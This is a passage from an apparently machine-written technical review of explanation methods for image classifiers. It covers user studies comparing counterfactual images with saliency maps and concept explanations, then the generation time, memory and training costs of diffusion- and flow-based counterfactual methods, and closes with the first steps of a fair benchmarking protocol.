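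A correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that the network uses it, so Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and measured the trained network's response. They recorded how often the decision flipped and how well a straight line predicted the change in the logit from the change in the attribute ($R^2$, from 0 to 1). The second measure was necessary because changing the background flipped 2.6% of decisions, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, but its effect had no consistent direction. $R^2$ was about 0.01 for the background and 0.31 for shape.

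The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, which turns a picture into a feature vector $z$. A linear function $w^\top z + b$ then gives the logit. Adding $\alpha w$ to $z$ changes the logit by exactly $\alpha\, w^\top w$, and running the network backwards turns the new vector into a picture. There is no separate generator, which removes one common reason for an edit to show something the classifier doesn't use.

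In the main study, 240 people were randomly assigned to three equal groups. The control group saw 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's output from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The counterfactual group saw a grid of the same size in which each row showed one animal edited to reach each of the five output levels. The third group saw concepts, patterns extracted automatically from the network's inner layers. Each concept was illustrated by example pictures with the matching regions highlighted. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

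Sixt and colleagues analysed 192 responses after excluding people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Decisions flipped | $R^2$ | Correct answer | Plain grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
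| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 2.3–3.6% | 0.00 | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the plain grid. The gap was 3.7 points (p = 0.441), and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 44% of the time if the two were equally good. Scores for the same kind of grid differed by more than that between two studies. In a smaller first study, 43 people used it and scored 73.4%, over seven points less than the grid group in the main study.

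Unequal exclusions also make the comparison slightly less certain. Of the 80 people in each group, the analysis kept 71 who saw the grid but only 62 who saw counterfactuals. If counterfactuals confused more people and the exclusions removed those people, the 84.5% figure is too high.

The results for single attributes are more interesting, though Sixt and colleagues did not preregister those tests. Counterfactuals clearly helped with colour. In the grid, both kinds of animal appear in many colours, and most participants missed the colour bias if they expected a relevant feature to separate the classes perfectly. A row of counterfactuals shows the same animal turning redder as the output moves towards Stretchy. The grid did well on shape, but that may be weak evidence that it explains the classifier, because shape correlates visibly with the class in the data. Sorted pictures would show this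 pattern even if the network used only the legs.

Counterfactuals misled people about the background. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure every attribute in the edited pictures, and found that the background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for leg position and 0.440 for colour. Even so, 21 people mentioned the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. A faithful method can therefore still mislead people if it also makes small irrelevant changes, because they can't tell which changes mattered. Diffusion methods that let the hair or background drift probably have the same problem.

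The concept group scored below chance (50%) on every attribute. The highlighted regions usually covered the whole animal, and participants could not tell whether its colour, shape or posture was responsible.

Sixt and colleagues did not test saliency maps, so their study does not directly compare them with counterfactuals. They designed Two4Two so that saliency maps would fail on it, since colour and shape occupy the same pixels and leg position matters only in relation to the spine. They instead chose two methods that might at least provide the necessary information. One of these, concept highlights, failed, which suggests that heatmaps would also have done badly.

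### Saliency maps and prediction

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's behaviour on ordinary photographs. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. For each of 14 photographs, 64 participants with a technical background predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse. They were shown 12 similar photographs with the network's results, six correct detections and six errors. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, and half saw the network's scores for its top ten classes. These halves overlapped, so some participants saw both and some saw neither.

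Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, the difference was less than one correct answer per person. The class scores made no significant difference, and the heatmaps did not make participants more confident.

Participants' predictions were worst when the network made mistakes, which is when an explanation would be most valuable. Across all groups, participants correctly predicted the network's output for 79.4% of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, but for only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of the animals it missed. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in 42.9%. A heatmap is little help when the network misses a horse, because there is hardly any evidence to highlight.

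Heatmaps changed what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% of those named by people who saw heatmaps were things a heatmap could mark, such as legs or a tail, compared with 54.6% for people who didn't. People without heatmaps more often mentioned colour and background. This shift in attention helps only if the network ignores such general properties. If it responds to the lighting, for example, a heatmap may draw attention away from the real cause of the classification.

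Colin and colleagues ran a larger series of prediction experiments, with 1,150 participants recruited online and about 240 left in each of three experiments after screening. Participants went through three rounds. In each, they studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, except in the control group without explanations, a heatmap. They then predicted the answers for seven new pictures without any heatmaps. The usefulness of a method after $K$ training pictures is its group's accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations:

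$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer, $\psi^{(K)}$ is the prediction of a participant trained with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is that of a participant trained on the same pictures without them. The overall score combines the three rounds. On a task with huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps averaged 82.5% over the rounds, compared with 61.6% for people without explanations, which gives a utility of about 1.34.

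| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The asterisks mark methods that were significantly better than no explanation. The husky classifier had learned to use the background, such as snow, which even a coarse Grad-CAM map can show. The leaf classifier separated two plant families that people can't tell apart by overall shape. The evidence was therefore in details such as veins and edges, and finer maps did best. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in both tasks. No method helped with the foxes, two classes that the network often confused.

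The uninformative map slightly lowered accuracy on the husky and fox tasks. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on the leaves task the group shown this map did slightly better than the group without explanations, so I would treat their conclusion as only a possibility.

They then checked whether automatic scores could have predicted these results. They measured fidelity with the deletion test, reversed so that higher is better. It did not predict utility. The relationship was, if anything, slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. The comparison covered only six methods per task, and the deletion test has its own biases, so the result doesn't show that fidelity is unimportant to readers.

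Visual complexity, measured by how well a heatmap compresses as a JPEG file, was a better predictor of usefulness on the husky task, where simpler maps helped more. It showed no clear pattern on the leaves. The best predictor was how similar the two classes' highlighted regions looked, measured with LPIPS. The maps helped less when these regions looked more alike. Similarity was high for every method on the foxes, whose ears look much the same in both species. These results from human participants are good evidence for the limit of heatmaps that the red pepper example illustrated.

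*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reused this design with 465 participants to test concept explanations. Its method identifies the internal features behind a prediction, then looks for image regions whose blurring switches those features off. It did significantly better than two older concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, on huskies versus wolves and otters versus beavers, but not on the two foxes. Selecting regions by testing the effect of blurring them may therefore help readers, although very similar classes remain difficult.

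The two studies also show why utility scores from different experiments can't be compared directly. For the same pair of fox species, participants without explanations averaged about 60% accuracy in Colin and colleagues' experiment and about 86% in Geng and colleagues'. With the higher baseline, even perfect predictions would give a utility of only 1.17.

### Counterfactual images against heatmaps

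In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) made the direct comparison that Two4Two lacks. They trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with 91.7% accuracy. They also trained a pair of GANs to convert X-rays classified as healthy into ones classified as pneumonia, and vice versa. A loss term penalised the GANs when the classifier's output differed from the intended label. With this term, 94.7% of the conversions changed the classifier's decision, compared with 37.8% without it. They trained the GANs towards a target probability of 1, rather than just over 0.5, because the edits had to be obvious to lay people.

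Each participant saw one kind of explanation: counterfactual X-rays, LRP heatmaps or the five most important patches according to LIME. The participants, who were not medical experts, predicted the classifier's decisions, described in their own words what they thought it relied on, and answered questionnaires on satisfaction, trust, emotions and confidence. Before recruiting, the researchers calculated that they needed 111 people to detect an effect of the expected size. They collected data from 122 people and kept the data from 118.

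*Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the earlier study, counterfactuals had significant advantages over heatmaps in both participants' satisfaction and their understanding of the classifier. This is the best evidence that counterfactual images can be more readable than saliency maps, but the task suited counterfactuals. X-rays in the pneumonia class have cloudy areas in the lungs, and a counterfactual shows the cloudiness appearing or clearing, while a heatmap only marks part of the lung. The study also had no group without explanations, so the difference could mean that the counterfactuals helped, the heatmaps confused people, or both.

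The result may not carry over to clinicians. A radiologist already knows what a cloudy lung means, and might only need to see where the classifier found it. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explainable AI in medical imaging, argues that counterfactuals help clinicians see how particular features affect a decision, but that realistic, clinically relevant ones are hard to produce. Its examples are mainly methods for generating explanations, and none of the experiments discussed here recruited clinicians as a group. A useful test would give radiologists a classifier with a planted flaw, such as reliance on a hospital's label, and count how many find the flaw with each kind of explanation.

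Goyal and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation in a teaching task. In each session, participants learned to tell two bird species apart from nine training photographs, then classified five new ones from memory. After a wrong answer in training, participants in one group of sessions learned only that it was wrong. Those in a second group also saw a Grad-CAM map, and those in a third saw highlights on the regions chosen by the region-swapping method. Test accuracy was 71.1%, 74.3% and 78.8% respectively.

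The ranking is what the researchers hoped for, but the evidence for it is weak. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, completed about six sessions each. The advantage of counterfactuals over no explanation reached a confidence level of 87%, below the usual 95%, and their advantage over Grad-CAM reached only 51%. A follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning found a larger difference between counterfactuals (72.4%) and no explanation (61.7%), but it left out Grad-CAM.

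### Showing what doesn't matter

A counterfactual doesn't show whether the features it left unchanged matter too. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes and colleagues tested a complementary kind of picture they call an alterfactual. It changes the irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the classifier's decision and the distance to the decision boundary the same. For the smiling woman, an alterfactual might change her hair, clothes and background but keep the smile.

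The classifier distinguished ankle boots from sneakers in small greyscale pictures. The researchers divided 131 participants into four groups, which saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither. Each person predicted the classifier's answers for eight pictures, four of which it had misclassified, then rated how relevant four features were.

People who saw alterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers better than people who saw no explanation, by 0.79 standard deviations, and better than people who saw counterfactuals, by 0.51. People who saw both kinds did better than those who saw no explanation, by 0.97 standard deviations, but not significantly better than those who saw only alterfactuals. People who saw only counterfactuals did not do significantly better than those who saw no explanation.

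However, the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of which features were relevant, so I doubt that the alterfactuals improved understanding. Participants could see the explanations while making their predictions, and could have copied the answer from them. The generator learned to produce alterfactuals that look like typical members of the class the classifier had assigned, so when the classifier mistook a sneaker for a boot, the alterfactual may have looked like a boot. Hiding the explanations during the test, as Colin and colleagues do, would show whether participants had learned to predict the classifier without them.

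The feature ratings also have a weakness, because the correct answers depend on other explanations. Mertes and colleagues chose the relevant and irrelevant features from their experience with the classifier and from LIME and SHAP, another attribution method. The control group also rated the features well, probably because people already know that boots have shafts.

The three groups that saw explanations differed in accuracy but reported almost identical satisfaction (3.54 for counterfactuals, 3.65 for alterfactuals and 3.58 for both). A study that measured only satisfaction would have missed the difference in accuracy.

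### Letting readers make the edits

Some of the confusion about counterfactuals may come from showing people only the finished edit. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) let 24 participants edit a photograph of a bird. Six menus each offered two versions of a body part, such as a red or a blue wing. After each change, participants saw the new prediction and an updated explanation, which was a heatmap, a list of concepts or a set of example regions. They also tried static versions of these explanations, versions with a slider that hid less important parts, and versions with labels that appeared under the cursor.

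Participants rated the editable version as significantly more informative than the other three, but half found it overwhelming. Six menus with two options each give 64 possible birds, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. In 61 of 72 trials, participants dealt with this by changing one part at a time and restoring it before trying the next. They were in effect running controlled experiments, which a single finished counterfactual doesn't allow.

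Of the 16 participants confused by the static concept explanations, six used the editing menus to work out what the display meant. However, ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions, and participants preferred the labels to the editing menus. The explanations were mock-ups rather than the output of a real classifier, and participants had only about two minutes per trial before the questions, which is little time to explore 64 combinations. The study is therefore better evidence about how people use counterfactuals than about how much they learn from them.

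### How people edit pictures themselves

Delaney and colleagues reversed the usual procedure by asking people to make the counterfactuals. They took 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified and told 42 computer science students about the errors, such as a 5 mistaken for a 3. The students then drew or erased pixels to help the program label the digit correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest possible changes. They also ran four methods on the same digits: the pixel search of Wachter and colleagues, CEM, REVISE and a prototype-guided search that they call VLK.

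People made much larger edits than the pixel search, CEM or VLK, by both L1 and L2. Asking people for the smallest possible changes reduced the size of their edits, but the edits were still larger than those made by these methods. REVISE, by contrast, made edits about as large as people's by L2 and larger by L1.

The network also classified the human edits with far more confidence, giving the intended digit an average probability of 0.94 over repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. The best of the four methods, VLK, reached 0.66, and REVISE only 0.33. The human edits were also closer to typical examples of the intended digit in the network's internal representation.

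A pilot study with five people and 30 quick doodles gave similar results. When the network mistook a drawing of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades. REVISE found no solution, and the other automatic methods changed a few pixels almost imperceptibly. People added to the drawings more often than they erased parts of them.

Delaney and colleagues averaged all the human edits of each picture before comparing them with the machine edits. An average picture can't be further from the original than the individual edits are on average, so people's own edits were, on average, at least as large as reported. This strengthens the finding about edit size. But averaging also removes individual quirks, which may make the result look more typical of its class than any one person's drawing, so the finding about typicality is weaker.

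In the dispute about how small an edit should be, the experiment supports Bender and colleagues' view that a clear change to a meaningful feature is better than a faint mixture, at least as a description of what people produce when they try to explain a mistake. It doesn't show that such edits are more faithful. The students knew the correct digit but not how the network worked, so they drew a better 5. If a stray mark in the corner had caused the network's mistake, the right explanation would have been to erase the mark, but nothing in the task would have led the students to do that.

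## Measuring generation time and training cost

The students in Delaney and colleagues' experiment drew their counterfactuals by hand, which would be far too slow for a whole dataset. Automatic methods are faster, but the computation they need ranges from about two runs of the classifier for the least demanding saliency maps to thousands of runs of a much larger network for some counterfactuals.

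### What to count

A pass is one run of a network on one image. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes gradients. Classifier and generator passes need to be counted separately because the networks can differ greatly in size. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, for example, the diffusion model has 554 million parameters and the smallest classifier has 25 million.

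Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications, allows all the networks to be compared on the same scale. Users experience wall-clock time, but it depends on the machine. Peak memory determines whether a method fits on a given graphics processor (GPU) and how many pictures it can process at once.

Failed attempts take time too. If one attempt costs $c$, including any automatic retries, and the flip rate is $\mathrm{FR}$, then $n$ successful counterfactuals cost about

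$$C(n) = C_{\text{train}} + \frac{n\,c}{\mathrm{FR}}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the one-off cost of training. A method that takes 2 seconds per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs 4 seconds per usable result. This formula suits an auditor who can replace a failed picture with another one. Someone who needs an explanation of one particular decision may never get it, however long the method runs.

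### Passes for a saliency map

A backward pass that computes only the gradient for the input takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The comparison of baselines below relies on this estimate and uses typical numbers of steps, copies and masks, which a user can change.

| Method | Classifier passes for one map | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Between 1 and 2 |
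| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100 |
| LIME, 1,000 altered copies | 1,000 forward | 1,000 |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 forward | 4,000 |

On a GPU that runs 2,000 forward passes per second, a plain gradient would take 1 millisecond, SmoothGrad 50 milliseconds and RISE 2 seconds. A saliency map can therefore take longer to generate than a counterfactual, which the fastest diffusion methods produce in about a second or less. However, the forward passes for RISE are independent, so several GPUs can split the work on a single map.

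Testing a saliency map can take longer than generating it. A deletion curve with 100 steps needs about 100 forward passes, which is about 50 times the computation of a plain gradient map. ROAR needs far more computation because it retrains five networks at each of ten removal levels, for a total of 50 training runs per method.

### Full denoising and the one-step estimate

Starting from step 60, DiME's full denoising takes 1,830 denoiser calls. The one-step estimate in FastDiME and MaskDiME takes 60 calls if the program reuses each noise prediction for the next guided step, and 120 if it recomputes the prediction. These are about 30 and 15 times fewer calls than DiME makes.

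The saving also grows with the starting step $\tau$, because full denoising takes $\tau(\tau+1)/2$ calls and the estimate takes as few as $\tau$. A speed-up measured at one starting step is therefore a poor guide to the speed-up at another. For medical images, *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) starts FastDiME from step 160 of 400. Full denoising from there would take 12,880 calls, about 80 times the estimate's minimum of 160.

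Both approaches also need a classifier gradient at each of the 60 guided steps, which reduces the overall saving. If a gradient took as long as a denoiser call, the totals would be equivalent to 1,890 and 120 denoiser calls, a ratio of about 16.

Weng and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 CelebA faces with the "smile" label, in batches of five, on an RTX 5000 GPU with 16 GB of memory. In their results, GMD is a related guidance method that passes the gradient back through the denoiser.

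| Method | Seconds per batch of 5 | Time for 1,000 faces | Memory (thousand MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 218.8 ± 72.6 | 12 h 10 min | 1.6 |
| ACE, $\ell_1$ version | 41.8 ± 0.7 | 2 h 18 min | 13.1 |
| GMD | 31.4 ± 6.6 | 1 h 46 min | 4.2 |
| FastDiME without its mask | 10.6 ± 4.0 | 36 min | 1.6 |
| FastDiME | 13.6 ± 5.1 | 46 min | 1.6 |
| FastDiME-2+ | 27.0 ± 10.4 | 1 h 31 min | 1.6 |

The full method, which produced the published quality scores, is about 16 times faster than DiME. Only the version without the mask achieves the advertised 20-fold speed-up. FastDiME-2+ runs the whole process twice and keeps the mask from the first run fixed in the second. This doubles the time and improves FID from 4.18 to 3.24.

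The ± figures show how much the time varied between batches. ACE's time hardly varied, while DiME's standard deviation was a third of its mean, probably because of retries. DiME and FastDiME try up to three weights for the classification loss, so a difficult face can take three times as long as an easy one, which for DiME would mean 5,490 denoiser calls.

Failures also increase the time per successful counterfactual. The $\ell_2$ version of ACE took 8.3 seconds per face, but its flip rate on this task is 84.3%, so it took about 9.9 seconds per success.

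### From DiME to MaskDiME

Guo and colleagues repeated this test on 1,000 CelebA faces in batches of five, using a 32 GB V100 GPU. MaskDiME was more than 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME.

Fewer denoiser calls explain much of the first figure but probably not all of it, because they alone could account for a ratio of at most 30, and the classifier gradients should lower that. They can't explain the second figure, since FastDiME also starts from step 60 and uses the one-step estimate. Guo and colleagues attribute part of the gain to their stronger gradient and masks, which flip the decision sooner and so require fewer changes of the classification weight. If MaskDiME always succeeded at the first weight and nothing else differed, FastDiME would have needed an average of 2.5 attempts per face. That is possible with three weights to try, but a published count of attempts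 would be better evidence than the total time.

MaskDiME's peak memory was about a tenth of that of ACE and RCSB. Such gaps arise from the path of the gradient. ACE backpropagates through the denoising steps, so the GPU has to keep the intermediate values of many denoiser runs until the backward pass has used them. DiME, FastDiME and MaskDiME avoid a backward pass through the denoiser by computing the gradient on the clean picture and rescaling it for the noisy one. Including even one denoiser run in the backward pass, as GMD does, adds time and memory. GMD's computation grows with the number of steps in the same way as FastDiME's, but it took three times as long as the version without a mask and used 2.6 times the memory.

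Memory also limits speed on large jobs. With ACE, Weng and colleagues could fit at most ten pictures at a time on the 16 GB card. FastDiME used about an eighth of ACE's memory for the same batch, so it could have processed many more pictures at once. Giving every method a batch of five makes the conditions equal but probably understates the advantage of methods that use little memory.

### Fewer generator runs in FiRe

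FiRe, which refines a picture at one noise level, replaces the 60 guided steps with at most 15 rounds. Zeng and colleagues reran all the methods on the same hardware, again on CelebA smiles in batches of five. FiRe took 6.37 minutes for 1,000 faces, about a third of MaskDiME's time of roughly 19 minutes.

FiRe saved more arithmetic than time. It used 1.28 quadrillion operations for the 1,000 faces, roughly an eighth of MaskDiME's total, or about 1.3 trillion per face. These rounded ratios imply that the GPU performed about 3.3 trillion operations per second with FiRe and 9 trillion with MaskDiME, so it was evidently less fully occupied with FiRe. Some steps, such as finding the largest connected region of the mask, take time but little arithmetic. An operation count alone would have overstated the speed-up by a factor of nearly three.

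Counting only generator passes would also be misleading, because it leaves out classifier gradients. In each round, FiRe computes a SmoothGrad map from 20 noisy copies of the picture, so ten rounds take 200 classifier gradients for the masks alone. MaskDiME needs only one mask gradient per step, about 60 in all. FiRe is still faster overall because it runs the generator far less often.

The limit of 15 rounds seldom affects the average time, since more than 99% of successful counterfactuals stop within ten. The last few rounds are spent almost entirely on the most difficult pictures, so the limit does affect how many attempts fail. On the larger CelebA-HQ faces, the flip rate was 92.4% with a limit of five rounds, 99.1% with ten and 99.9% with fifteen.

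### Flow-based methods

CLEAR runs a flow on compressed images and takes 20 steps. Zeng and colleagues timed it on 1,000 CelebA-HQ faces of 256 by 256 pixels, in batches of three, on an AMD MI250X GPU. It was 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58.1 times faster than DiME. It needs no new training when a suitable public model exists, and one was available for these faces.

Halving CLEAR's steps from 20 to 10 lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 90.1%, but it also reduced the steps per successful flip from 20 to 11. The tenth of images that did not flip are presumably the harder ones, which may be those an auditor most wants to understand. Doubling the steps to 40 left the flip rate almost unchanged at 99.5% and worsened FID from 2.18 to 3.66.

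LeapFactual reports training times on a single A100 GPU. The flow took about 80 seconds to train for handwritten digits, 2 hours for galaxies and 22 hours for 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images of faces. These times exclude training the autoencoder or image generator that the flow relies on.

Generation time depends on the number of leaps, each of which runs the flow in both directions, decodes a picture and queries the classifier. Cao and colleagues allowed up to 15 leaps for digits, 10 for faces and 250 for galaxies. Raising the limit for galaxies from 100 to 250 increased the share that reached the target class from 97.2% to 98.3%. The method stops as soon as the decision changes, so only difficult pictures use the extra leaps.

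Sevellec and colleagues compare operation counts instead of times. They report that on CIFAR-10, CounterFlow uses 1.73 billion operations per image, C3LT uses 3.93 billion, and FastDiME uses about 900 times as many as CounterFlow. On digits, CounterFlow uses 175 million, C3LT 224 million and LeapFactual 0.86 million.

CounterFlow's operation counts look too low. They are supposed to cover all 40 steps of the flow, but the 175 million operations reported for digits would then be about 4.4 million per step, fewer than the network's 4.64 million parameters. A convolutional network applies most of its weights at many positions in the image, so a single run should take far more operations than it has weights. The published count more likely covers one step. If so, a complete CIFAR-10 counterfactual takes about 69 billion operations, which is about 18 times as many as C3LT rather than fewer than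 half as many. CounterFlow would then use about 22 times fewer operations than FastDiME, rather than 900 times fewer, provided that FastDiME's figure covers its whole process. The LeapFactual count may have a similar problem, since 0.86 million operations seem too few for repeated decoding.

FastDiME reached the target class in only 16% of cases on CIFAR-10, so each success took on average about six times as much computation as a single attempt.

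### When training pays for itself

A method that needs training but generates faster becomes the cheaper choice after enough explanations. The break-even number is the training time divided by the time saved per explanation:

$$n^* = \frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

FiRe's generator for CelebA took 20.4 hours (1,224 minutes) to train on four MI250X GPUs. FiRe then takes about 6.4 minutes to explain 1,000 faces, compared with 19.1 for MaskDiME, a saving of 12.7 minutes. The time saved therefore equals the training time after about 96,000 explanations, nearly half the number of photographs in CelebA (roughly 200,000).

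This calculation uses wall-clock time. Training took 81.6 GPU-hours, four times the wall-clock time, because it ran on four GPUs. If generation uses one GPU, the break-even point in GPU-hours rises to about 384,000 explanations. GPU-hours are the better unit for someone who rents the hardware, and wall-clock time for someone with a deadline and idle GPUs.

Both results are rough. "About 3 times faster" could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5 times, which would put the first break-even point between 77,000 and 128,000. The calculation also assumes that training and generation run on equally fast GPUs, but Zeng and colleagues name only the GPUs used for training.

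The number of explanations needed to make up for FiRe's training time depends even more on the method it is compared with than on the rounding. If DiME is 30 times slower than MaskDiME, it takes about nine and a half hours per 1,000 faces, and using FiRe instead makes up for the training time after roughly 2,200 explanations. Compared with CLEAR, which reuses a public model, FiRe might never save enough time to make up for its training.

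The calculation also assumes that MaskDiME's diffusion model already exists. It does for faces, but a hospital with an unusual type of scan might have to train a generator for either method. Only the difference in training time would then matter, and FiRe could take less total time from the first explanation. The hospital can't estimate its training time from image size alone. FiRe's generator took 12.0 hours to train on CelebA-HQ and 8.5 hours on chest X-rays, both less than on CelebA, which has smaller images.

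FiRe's generator doesn't depend on the classifier, so explanations of all classifiers for the same kind of image count towards its break-even point. LeapFactual needs a new flow for each classifier, so explaining a face classifier that changes every month would take 264 GPU-hours of training a year.

### Why published times are hard to compare

Most of the timing experiments follow similar protocols, but their conditions still differ.

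| Method tested | Pictures | GPU | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDiME | 1,000 CelebA, 128 × 128 | RTX 5000, 16 GB | 5 |
| MaskDiME | 1,000 CelebA, 128 × 128 | V100, 32 GB | 5 |
| FiRe | 1,000 CelebA, 128 × 128 | Not named | 5 |
| CLEAR | 1,000 CelebA-HQ, 256 × 256 | MI250X, 64 GB | 3 |

Even the speed ratio between two methods can change with these conditions. Guo and colleagues measured MaskDiME as more than 30 times faster than DiME, but the times in the CLEAR experiment give a ratio of only about 23 (58.1 / 2.5). The two experiments used different pictures, GPUs and batch sizes, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Multiplying speed-ups from different papers to rank FiRe against CLEAR would therefore be unreliable.

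Batch size matters because a large GPU may take almost as long to process one small picture as five. It also interacts with stopping rules. If one picture in a batch of five needs ten rounds and the others need four, a simple program keeps all five on the GPU until the slowest has finished. Removing pictures as they finish makes the same method look faster.

Studies also time different steps. Zeng and colleagues include the masks and classifier guidance in FiRe's time but leave out loading data and saving images. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, though users also wait for those steps. ECED, which also works on compressed images, fine-tunes its decoder for every input. This fine-tuning is technically training, but it belongs in the generation time because it is repeated for every explanation.

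Some comparisons, such as that of Kareem and colleagues, stop searches after a time limit. With a limit of one minute, a method that often reaches it will still average less than a minute, even if the unfinished searches would have needed an hour. Comparisons should therefore report the share of searches that reach the limit beside the average.

Operation counts do not depend on the machine, but they do depend on how operations are defined. Some programs count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two. The count also depends on the solver. Sevellec and colleagues computed CounterFlow's scores and costs with 40 fixed steps, but made their example pictures with a more elaborate solver that gives better visual results, so the published cost does not apply to those pictures.

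A sound timing test uses the same GPU, images and classifier for every method. It discards the first few runs, which include setup, and stops the clock only after the GPU has finished, since GPU commands return before their work is done. It reports times for single images and for the largest batch that fits in memory, to measure both latency and throughput. It gives the mean, the median and the slowest tenth of times, counts failures and retries, and states training compute in GPU-hours.

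### Waiting for one explanation and auditing a dataset

A common rule of thumb in interface design is that people notice a delay of about one second and lose concentration after about ten. Saliency maps that need between one and a few dozen passes easily take less than a second on a modern GPU. For counterfactuals, published averages can understate the delay, because they divide the time for a batch by the number of images. FastDiME averages 2.8 seconds per face, but a batch of five took 13.6 seconds, so a user who wants one explanation would wait somewhere between the two. By the same reasoning, FiRe's delay is between 0.4 and 1.9 seconds, and DiME's is between 44 seconds and more than three and a half minutes.

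Delays add up when a reader explores several changes to an image. The participants in Panigrahi and colleagues' study changed one part of a bird at a time and had about two minutes per trial. If each explanation had taken 44 seconds, they could have seen only two per trial.

Extra GPUs do little to shorten the wait for a single explanation, because each diffusion step depends on the result of the previous one. They do speed up an audit, since the images are independent and can be split across any number of GPUs. At the speeds Weng and colleagues measured, one GPU would take about five days to process 10,000 faces with DiME, 23 hours with ACE and under eight hours with FastDiME. Five GPUs would cut DiME's time to about a day.

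*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* reports a large audit that generated 92,400 counterfactuals for seven classifiers in about two days, using four A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. Each picture took 1.9 seconds of elapsed time, or about 7.5 seconds of GPU time. Memory was the main obstacle, because the gradient had to pass through the diffusion model. For the largest classifiers, one GPU held the classifier and the other three ran the diffusion model. The researchers also wanted to measure diversity by repeating the runs with different random noise, but they did not have enough hardware. Five runs would have taken about ten days.

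With FastDiME, human review becomes the bottleneck. A person who spends ten seconds on each counterfactual needs 28 hours to review 10,000, several times longer than FastDiME needs to generate them.

Weng and colleagues avoid this inspection when the auditor already suspects a particular feature. They add or remove the feature, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray, using a separate classifier as a guide, and then measure how much the diagnostic classifier's output changes. The average change was 0.36 for a classifier trained on data in which every patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker, and 0.12 for one trained on balanced data. The auditor can reuse the edited pictures to test any number of diagnostic classifiers, and each additional test takes only forward passes. But the test covers only the suspected feature, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for still has to inspect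 individual explanations.

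## Running the comparison and reading the results table

Published scores for fidelity, readability and computation cost seldom come from the same classifier, images and target classes. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark with 14 counterfactual methods, cites differences in data splits, models and metrics as obstacles to fair comparison. Someone choosing a method may therefore have to run a new comparison, or at least judge how much of a published ranking a new comparison would reproduce.

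### The order of work

The tester has to make most decisions before generating the first explanation, because someone who has seen some results can easily drift towards images or settings that favour one method.

1. Fix the classifier, so that every method explains the same saved weights. A publicly available pretrained classifier, like those Sevellec and colleagues used, lets other researchers do the same.
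2. Draw the images at random from the test set, including some that the classifier gets wrong. The ImageNet protocol in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* uses only correctly classified training images, which leaves out the mistakes people most want explained.
3. Choose the target classes by a rule, such as all of them or always the second most probable.
4. Set one time limit, one type of hardware and one tuning budget for all methods, and tune on separate images.
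5. Use the same generator wherever possible, as Cao and colleagues did with their autoencoder. A generator trained on billions of web images can add features that an ImageNet classifier has never seen, which is why the region-constraint paper uses one trained on the classifier's own data.
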